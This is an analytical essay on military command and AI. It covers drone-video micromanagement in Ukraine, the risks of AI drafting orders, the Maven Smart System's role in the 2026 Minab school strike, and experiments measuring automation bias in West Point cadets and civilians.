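Units that share a map can still fail to coordinate. In January 2025 a drone unit near Pokrovsk had targets to attack over two hours. Its battalion had arranged a gap in its radio jamming, but the neighbouring units had not, and the crews could not easily find out who was still jamming them. The operation took eight hours. The author recommends that neighbouring companies settle such conflicts between themselves, because higher headquarters became overloaded when they tried to do it for everyone.

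In *Data Defeat*, US Army officer C. Wayne Culbreth doubts that small command posts can cope with so much information. A brigade commander may have a staff of 150 to interpret the same map and video that a company commander is watching on a tablet in a basement. Culbreth's argument is about American designs. The six-person post shows that a small team can manage, at least when it chooses which feeds to open.

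### Generals who direct companies

Evidence from the field also supports the pessimists. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief until July 2026, often contacted battalion or company commanders directly in sectors he thought important, to take their reports and direct their actions, according to the Australian article. The article does not trace what followed in those sectors, but it warns of the usual effects when senior commanders in any army intervene this way. Units often start to wait for instructions. The headquarters in between lose track of what the senior commander wants and struggle to take charge again when he turns his attention elsewhere. The senior commander's own headquarters shifts effort from the wider campaign to small-unit fighting.

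*Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (Kyrylenko and Romanenko, 2025) quotes a military source who said the General Staff was sending out coordinates for the positions of squads, which have only a handful of soldiers. The source thought this was a matter for a platoon commander at most. The orders reportedly threatened criminal liability for anyone who did not comply. Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister who lost his post in the same month as Syrskyi, made a similar accusation. Fedorov was not a neutral witness, since he had been trying to have Syrskyi removed.

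This is fairly good evidence that senior officers directed small units, but weaker evidence that video caused them to. Kyrylenko and Romanenko's source does not mention video, and a general can choose a squad's position from a paper map. Ukrainian officers often blame an older habit. One said in CEPA's *Ukraine's New Generals Battle the Old System* that he had to justify any extra artillery rounds he fired on his own initiative with extensive paperwork. Another blamed a "Soviet mindset".

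But armies without a Soviet past have the same problem. In *Tactical Generals*, Singer (2009) describes an American four-star general who proudly recounted watching two hours of drone footage of a compound before ordering the strike himself. Most likely, habit makes a general want to intervene and live video makes it easy. The Australian article suggests two further motives. Many senior officers know small-unit fighting better than high command, so they return to it under pressure. They also want to protect soldiers they can see getting into trouble.

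Senior commanders should sometimes intervene. For example, a company may break through and keep advancing while enemy shelling disrupts the jammers that protect it from drones. Its battalion can't easily tell where the protection now ends, but a higher headquarters with a survey of radio signals can. A warning about that boundary, unlike an order to move two men to another trench, tells the company commander something he didn't know and leaves the decision to him.

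Russian units use an extreme form of remote direction. They send groups of two to five soldiers towards Ukrainian lines, each with a radio around his neck, while a command post follows them by drone and guides them to their hiding place, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. This method requires little skill from poorly trained infantry, but someone must keep watching them, and soldiers who have only followed directions may not know what to do if the radio fails.

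### What the video leaves out

A commander watching from 20 kilometres away usually hears nothing from the ground, so he misses an engine behind a wood or a machine gun that has just opened fire. From above, a muddy slope can look like an easy walk. The frame is also narrow. A camera with a 20-degree field of view, looking at troops 500 metres away, shows a strip

2 × 500 × tan(10°) = 176 metres

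wide. In Ukraine that is roughly the ground one squad covers, and a brigade's front is at least 15 kilometres, or about 85 such frames. A general who zooms in on one squad knows a great deal about it and, for as long as he watches, very little about the other 84 frames.

In the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military strategy, writes that a unit's icon may not show whether the leader has slept in 48 hours, whether two platoons have lost their best sergeants or whether the soldiers trust the new replacements. He warns of an "illusion of control", and Culbreth similarly argues that live video makes senior officers feel as if they were present at the fight. Neither tests this, but it is plausible that officers who are rightly confident about what a sharp picture shows easily become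 too confident about what it leaves out.

Some evidence from Ukraine supports this. Ukrainian analysts told RUSI that drone strikes destroy only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest, because many guns that are hit can be repaired. Video of a strike doesn't show later repairs. Leaders with access to the same data also disagreed about Russian losses. Fedorov said that since December 2025 Russia had been losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them, while Syrskyi said that the Russian force at the front had grown slightly since the start of 2026.

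Live video can expose a false report about where a unit is, but it is much less useful for exposing a false report that the unit is fit to attack. Commanders therefore still need reports from people with the unit. Syrskyi's successor, Mykhailo Drapatyi, must reward subordinates for telling the truth, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi faces a manpower mess of Syrskyi's making*.

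### How an order changes on the way down

A staff can distort an order without any software. In August 1915 the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin, whose memoir McDermott translated, received an instruction to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps, but his regiment had already been withdrawing for hours. Division headquarters reprimanded him in writing, yet when he met the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of his actions. The staff had written the reprimand largely to protect themselves in a dispute with the other formation.

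Delta's reward scheme can also give units a reason to depart from a commander's orders. It gives them points for confirmed drone strikes, and Meduza reports that front-line officers say the incentive to kill Russian soldiers conflicts with other missions, chiefly supporting their own infantry. In Babel's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, former company commander Ryan O'Leary complained that drone pilots concentrated on infantry because it looked impressive on video and produced good statistics, while nobody attacked supply lines further back. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that the problem was resources.

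AI could alter orders more directly. Delta's developers told CSIS around the end of 2024 that they wanted software to extract meaning from text and turn it into map objects. In August 2026 Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said that commanders would soon test a chatbot called SPECTR when planning attacks. Neither tool was described as writing orders, so the dangers are inferred rather than observed.

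An invented example shows how splitting an order between units could go wrong. A brigade commander writes, "Hold the village until 18:00 so the wounded can cross the bridge behind it. Withdraw once they are across." A program sends the infantry company "hold the village until 18:00", the drone unit "watch the northern road" and the engineers "keep the bridge open". Each instruction is accurate, but the company's omits the reason for holding the village. The company would therefore stay under fire 90 minutes longer than necessary if the wounded crossed at 16:30, and leave an hour too early if they crossed at 19:00. A map marker would have much the same fault, because it can show a place and a time but has no obvious way to show a reason.

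A program that drafts orders could also add requirements. It might turn "Take the tree line if you can do it with few losses" into "Seize the tree line by 14:00", which removes the condition and invents a deadline. Translation is another risk, because military terms do not match exactly between armies. In RUSI's account of Ukrainian attacks, to "fix" the enemy means to keep him where he is. A translation that turned "fix the enemy in the village" into "hold the village" would send soldiers to occupy it.

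Culbreth wants AI to sort information by its bearing on the commander's intent, and to hide a neighbouring unit's video until something in it affects the company's task. This could save a tired captain from watching a lot of video. But if the program has stored the intent as "hold the village until 18:00", without the purpose of letting the wounded cross, it will treat the news that they crossed at 16:30 as irrelevant and may hide the one message that would have led the company to leave.

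Reading the order back guards against some of these errors. If the company commander repeats it word for word, the brigade commander will catch a wrong time or place, but she may not notice a missing reason. It works better if he explains in his own words what he must achieve, why, and what would make him stop. If he says he will stay until six whatever happens, she can ask what he will do if the wounded are already across. The US Army has a similar routine, the confirmation brief, which subordinate leaders give immediately after receiving an order.

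The person who will carry out the order has to explain it directly to the person who gave it. A staff officer who approved the program's draft may not have noticed what it left out. If another program writes the read-back from the company's version of the order, the read-back will match that version and still leave out the wounded.

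## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, the American counterpart to Delta, shows intelligence, friendly forces and possible targets on one map, and an officer can order a strike from the same screen. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used it to prepare the opening attack on Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An American military database still listed the site as a base, although a school had stood there for almost ten years.

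### How Maven handles a target

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports a similar backlog in commercial satellite images: in 2022, a single analyst would have needed 85 years to look through one day's images from one company, Maxar. Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

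The Smart System is the platform on which officers see and use the results. It first combines data from drones, satellites, radars and listening posts on one map. These sources often record data in incompatible formats, so analysts used to consult several separate systems and even printouts. In 2024 Centcom's version drew on 179 sources.

Computer-vision models then search images and live video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Military Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The models have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to the versions in use in 2026.

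Maven can also nominate targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that Maven compares military databases with other material, which may include social media, to identify possible targets before and during a war. Another program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could carry out a strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

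All this is part of a longer planning process. As Defense One describes it, a commander asks for options, and the intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff write orders for each unit. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Maven shortens several of these steps, but every step after the database is built depends on the database being right.

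### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's value comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Its first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022, however, a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes an assessment that dates this result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, and says that many regard the 2003 targeting cell as the most efficient in American history.

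This is good evidence that a small team can process targets quickly, but weaker evidence that it checks them equally well. The comparison is between 20 people in exercises and 2,000 fighting a war. The Iraq cell also dealt with time-critical targets, which a force must hit before they move or disappear. That work differs from checking whether a building on an old list is still a barracks.

Much of the saving came from clerical work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its members did as much analysis as

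2,000 × 0.03 = 60

people who did nothing else. A team of 20 that never had to gather data would do only a third as much. Cukor was making a rough remark about the whole period before Maven, and software now does some of the analysis. Still, a hundredfold cut in staff probably removed some thinking along with the copying. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the comparison with 2003 does not test this.

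Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Each transfer wasted time, but it also gave another person a reason to look at the target.

### Adoption and language models in 2026

By early 2026, all the US combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, had Maven licences. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 9 March, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the Pentagon until the end of the fiscal year to make Maven a program of record, which brings steadier funding. His memo also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office.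 Experts told DefenseScoop (2026) that transparency and oversight were becoming more important as Maven spread, and they were unhappy that the Pentagon would not discuss the transfer.

Maven is now used for much more than targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. DefenseScoop reported that the Marine Corps requires its units to send situation reports through an app inside Maven, so the platform now carries routine reports up the chain of command as well as targets. Some sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) questioned the early effects of the push to build command and control around Maven.

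Language models let officers question Maven in ordinary English. They also summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. At the time of the Minab strike the model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon has since dropped it after a dispute over the terms of use. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that "it's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he said the department now relied on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on models it can run itself, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. His list covers the whole department, so it does not show which model does which job in Maven.

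Replacing Anthropic's models took longer than the Pentagon had planned. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a deadline of the end of August, but in September the department was still preparing to move its classified work by October. BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* said that staff were still using Claude in the week before the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped.

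Accounts of Claude's role in targeting also differ. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes it as an interface that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not itself recommend targets. The BBC's sources said Claude and other language models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike.

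### An inquiry that nobody outside government has read

The missiles struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning. Hegseth later announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026).

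Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry in September 2026, drawing on more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and The New Indian Express both retell it in detail. Bloomberg's sources blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed process, cuts to civilian-protection staff and excessive reliance on AI. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had their own decisions to defend.

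In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried the story, along with a Pentagon official's statement that the investigation was continuing. The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional site's summary of an article in The Atlantic. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

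The number of dead is also uncertain.

| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | "scores" |
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Minab's general prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The March figure appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty's figure and that of state media, which counted 14 teachers besides the children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks it down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The prosecutor's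 total is also lower than the earlier Iranian claims, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. The American government has not confirmed any of these numbers.

### The classification and the 2019 note

The error began years before Centcom prepared its list. In 2013 satellite images showed the future school building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's sources dated the new walls and entrances to about 2017, and said that images from the following year showed brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities. In 2019 an analyst recorded some of these changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs much of Iran's missile and naval forces.

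This part of the error did not require AI, since a paper note put in the wrong filing cabinet could have had the same result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 as one of the errors commanders have made despite large staffs and rigorous processes.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials had relied on images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the football field should already have been visible in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been slightly older or too coarse to show the field, or nobody may have checked them for signs of a school. In that last case, the officials already had evidence of the school, and newer images might not have helped much.

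The 2019 note also shows a limit of data fusion. Bloomberg reported that Maven has more than 150 inputs, but it is unclear whether the analyst's system was one of them. If it was not, nothing on the map would have shown that its data was missing.

### Warnings on old records

In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records of Iranian targets were out of date and needed review. According to Straight Arrow News, three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The records came from an old database called MIDB and from MARS, the AI-supported system due to replace it.

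If this account is right, trust in software explains less of the failure, because a system displayed a warning and people overrode it. It is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that everyone who handled the site remained highly confident it was military. Both could be true if staff had come to see a "review needed" notice as a formality.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose 300 of 1,000 records carry such a notice, and three of the 300 describe places that have changed. Ignoring a notice would then cause no error 99 times in 100. Checking all 300 at two hours each would take 600 hours, or five ten-hour days for 12 analysts. A large headquarters could have found 12 analysts, but only by taking them off other work or starting earlier. Commanders without AI could have made the same choice, though probably with fewer records to rush through.

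### Did Maven recommend the school?

The Free Press Journal writes that Centcom staff ran the site through Maven along with many others, and that the site "emerged as one of the recommended targets" for the first day. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Maven, which incorporates Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets that day.

Other accounts give people a larger role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the compound had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. A news report quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) cites people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said in March that Centcom officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting does not show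 that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

The word "recommended" could mean several things. Maven may have proposed the site after comparing databases. It may have moved a site already on the list higher because an IRGC facility near the Strait of Hormuz fitted what the planners had asked for. Or officers may have chosen the site themselves and used Maven only to store it and pick a weapon. Maven's ranking would have helped put the school among the first day's targets only if Maven proposed or promoted the site. The published evidence does not establish which of these happened, but investigators examined computer logs that may well record it.

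A clerk typing up a list from the same database would have copied the same wrong entry, so the error could have got through this step without AI. But a clerk would have worked more slowly and might not have reached that entry before the war began.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so planners had only days to assess and approve the target list. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut some of the work on each target from hours to minutes.

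A longer list is likely to contain more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that one record in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The chance that a list contains at least one such record is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% for 100 targets

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63% for 1,000 targets

The Minab site might have made the shorter list too, since nobody has published how Centcom ranked it.

In his October interview Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, the time spent planning each strike fell from four person-hours to 14.4 seconds. Other people still review the targets, and much of the planning concerns weapons and timing, so these figures don't measure the time spent on checking. But someone who works on a strike for four hours may become curious about the place and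 look it up, which nobody can do in 14 seconds.

Sankar's figures also suggest that the United States could have planned such an attack without Maven if it had allowed two weeks. The hurry came partly from the decision about when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, "especially when the operations are launched by choice".

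### The reviews before the strike

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, who study the risk to civilians and suggest ways to reduce it, by about 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The review was not compulsory, so a full team might not have done it either. At half an hour per target, ten people working ten hours a day could have reviewed 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would have needed 50 days. Centcom later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. The published accounts do not link the cuts to Maven, so the site would probably have gone without this review even if the military had not used AI.

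Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still reviewed and approved the site, and investigators found that they were confident throughout. Having many reviewers gave little protection because they all relied on the same classification. A lawyer who is asked whether the force may attack an IRGC base will give sound advice about a base, even if the site is a school. The nuclear example, in which two programs read the same satellite data, had the same weakness, though here most of the repetition came from people.

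Albergotti describes a further check that would normally take place 24 to 48 hours before a strike. People review the targets again, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Military experts told him it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The order of these steps seems badly chosen, because software can search thousands of images for small changes without tiring, yet people use it only on sites they already find suspicious. Using AI more at this stage might have saved the school.

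### Expecting software to catch stale data

According to Bloomberg's sources, some people at Centcom seemed to trust Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated intelligence or contradictions in the data. This would be automation bias even if they followed no bad advice and only took the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound.

The mistake is easy to make and can be large. Suppose that 2% of the records are out of date, and an officer believes that Maven catches nine in ten of those. When no alert appears, she will put the chance that a record is out of date at

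(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) = 0.002

or 0.2%. If Maven does not check the age of records at all, the chance is still 2%. In a list of 1,000 targets she expects two bad records when there are 20. Given what she believes, it is quite reasonable for her to spend her time on something else.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Sankar called the account of over-reliance inaccurate and thought human error likely, but said that people should wait for the final report. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. They added that users can come to expect more from a system than the contract promises.

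Palantir's answer is reasonable as far as the contract goes, but it does not show what Centcom's staff had learned about Maven's limits, either in training or from the screen. Users may expect a system that combines more than 150 inputs to detect conflicts between them. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS quotes, offers users "real-time understanding" of the battlefield, which may lead them to believe that the data are current.

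The evidence of over-reliance is still fairly thin. It comes from anonymous officials describing an impression of "some personnel", and it does not establish that any of those people handled the Minab record. Officers could also have trusted the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification just as much on paper. In March, officials called the failure to double-check the outdated information an important unanswered question. It is plausible that personnel expected Maven to do the checking, but haste and ordinary trust in a colleague's work could also explain the failure.

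### Stale data or tempo

Two explanations of the strike appeared in March, and they still compete. Albergotti argues that people were to blame, because analysts missed the changes in the images or failed to enter them in the database. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have found the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, which is strong evidence that the information existed and that a machine could have found it, but not that anyone had set a machine to look. One of his interviewees, Jack Shanahan, another early leader of Project Maven, warned of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

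Defense One argues that Maven processed targets faster than people could verify them. Its main evidence is that nobody caught the error, which is weak support because slow organisations miss errors too. The record had been wrong for years before the rush began, and the analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 was not preparing for an imminent war. Later reports from CNN and Bloomberg support the argument better, because sources for both described the rush, and CNN's said that it led commanders to approve old records.

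Old data explain how the school got onto a target list. The haste of the final days better explains why it stayed there, and staff cuts made it more likely to stay. Reliance on Maven may have contributed, but the published evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for haste.

A UN investigation concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The same standard applies whatever tools are used, but faster software can make more verification feasible. If planning a strike takes minutes instead of hours, some of the time saved could go into checking what is at the address. Centcom appears to have used it to strike more targets sooner.

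### The check added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that go back over the intelligence behind each target, look for anything that should rule it out, and point out contradictions that staff may have overlooked. Clubic reports that Palantir uses AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, to check a part of the process that the company does not run. Palantir says it was not responsible for checking the data that these functions now review.

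The idea fits the error at Minab because the program searches for reasons to reject a target. It might have found the school if it had access to the analyst's note, recent satellite images or Iranian websites. Without any of these, it would have relied on the same outdated record as everyone else.

It could also save a lot of time. Suppose that two of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that the program flags both of them and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Staff would have about 52 targets to check. At half an hour each, that would take 26 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But only one flag in 26 would be right, and staff who are short of time might dismiss the flags, as commanders reportedly did with the earlier warnings.

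Any out-of-date record that the program fails to flag may become harder to catch, because staff who assumed that Maven was checking the data could previously have learned that they were wrong, but would now be partly right. How much they should rely on the new check depends on the share of out-of-date records it finds, which reports about it don't give. Centcom could measure this share by adding records it knows are out of date to a practice list and counting how many the program flags.

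## Experiments on how soldiers use AI advice

The claim that staff relied too much on Maven before the Minab strike rests on officials' impressions, and nobody can test it by rerunning the approval of the target list without Maven. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving similar people the same task, changing only the source of the advice, and deciding beforehand whether the advice will be right. Military experiments in the past few years have mostly found less automation bias than accounts from Gaza and Iran suggest, and often some distrust of AI, but the results depend heavily on what each experiment counted as trust.

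### The aircraft-identification task

Two of the studies use the same task. Participants have seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They complete five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft is covered. In the five easier real rounds, they can still see enough to work out the answer. In some of the harder ones, one of the three features is completely hidden.

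After the participant answers, a message gives a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It describes the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through them. The participant then keeps or changes the first answer. In about one in nine rounds, the participant gets no advice and the first answer stands. The researchers randomly set whether the advice is right, so they can count how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one.

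Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in a 2022 survey, with 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

The researchers expected reliance on AI to follow a curve because of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. The results supported this. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how the message described the adviser.

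The survey probably included few real experts from whom to estimate the upper end of the curve. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. The measure of background also counted familiarity and experience, so a person could score fairly high without passing the quiz.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military in an aircraft identification task, because fairly junior personnel do this work and they saw no reason why such people would do it differently from anyone else. Three years later, however, a group of future officers performed the task differently from the public.

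### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture.

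| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of the rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows both show how often participants followed wrong advice, first as a share of all rounds and then as a share of the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the percentages in the last row are roughly double. The last row is more useful because it leaves out the rounds in which there was no wrong advice to follow. Its percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

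The gap is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for civilians, and guessing would have scored 50%. Some civilians may have misunderstood the instructions or not tried very hard, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability.

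The evidence for AI education in particular is weak. On the 0-to-1 index of AI background, cadets scored 0.41 and civilians scored 0.25, but background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for group. The model tested only for a linear relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey. It is also possible that West Point selects people who stick to their decisions, or that cadets took a military exercise more seriously.

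Cadets agreed more strongly than civilians that AI has many beneficial applications, but less strongly that it is more accurate than people. Net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, was 88 for cadets and 73 for civilians on the first statement, and minus 7 for cadets and plus 27 for civilians on the second.

Cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate of changed answers, 14%, without explanation, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. Civilians hardly reacted to either distinction.

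The paper takes the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the label in this experiment carried no information. The adviser described as well tested was also wrong about half the time. Cadets were responding to a claim about quality that a supplier could also make about a poor system.

### The 45% figure for algorithm aversion

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. It concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Given the number of rounds, however, the 45% figure seems to measure something else.

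Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is therefore

236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524

The paper's percentage is based on 516 rounds, so it seems to cover nearly all rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet might correctly answer "enemy", see the same answer from the algorithm, and keep hers. If the researchers counted every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, they counted her as rejecting advice she agreed with. The civilian figures also fit this explanation, with 1,560 rounds expected and 1,592 reported. The paper's appendix does not make clear whether the researchers counted rounds this way.

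A rough estimate shows how much this could change the result. The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, the AI agreed with them in 199 of those rounds and disagreed in 59. The paper counts 229 rejections. Taking away the 199 agreements leaves 30 real ones:

30 / 59 = 51% of the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the cadet

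30 / 516 = 6% of all the rounds

Cadets probably did worse under time pressure than during practice. If only 65% of their first answers were right, the same calculation gives 68% and 12%. Either way, 45% is neither the share of good advice that cadets rejected when it contradicted them, which may have been higher, nor the share of rounds in which they made that mistake, which was probably much lower.

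The finding that cadets and civilians were equally averse is also doubtful. If cadets' first answers were right more often, more of the responses counted as rejections were cases where they already agreed with the advice. If first answers were as accurate as practice scores, civilians would have refused about 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them, compared with 51% for cadets. The difference would be smaller if the two groups' first answers were closer in accuracy than their practice scores.

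Even a real refusal to change an answer does not show that a cadet distrusted algorithms. The paper acknowledges that a participant may have felt sure of the first answer, and cadets were about as reluctant to change it for a human analyst. Refusing was also a good policy, because the question had two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, which is no better than chance. Most cadets could do better by looking at the wings. They had no way of knowing this, since nobody told them how often the adviser was right.

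The paper cites the Vincennes as a real case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. But the investigation of that accident showed that Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the case has the same flaw as the 45% figure, which is that there may have been no advice to reject.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

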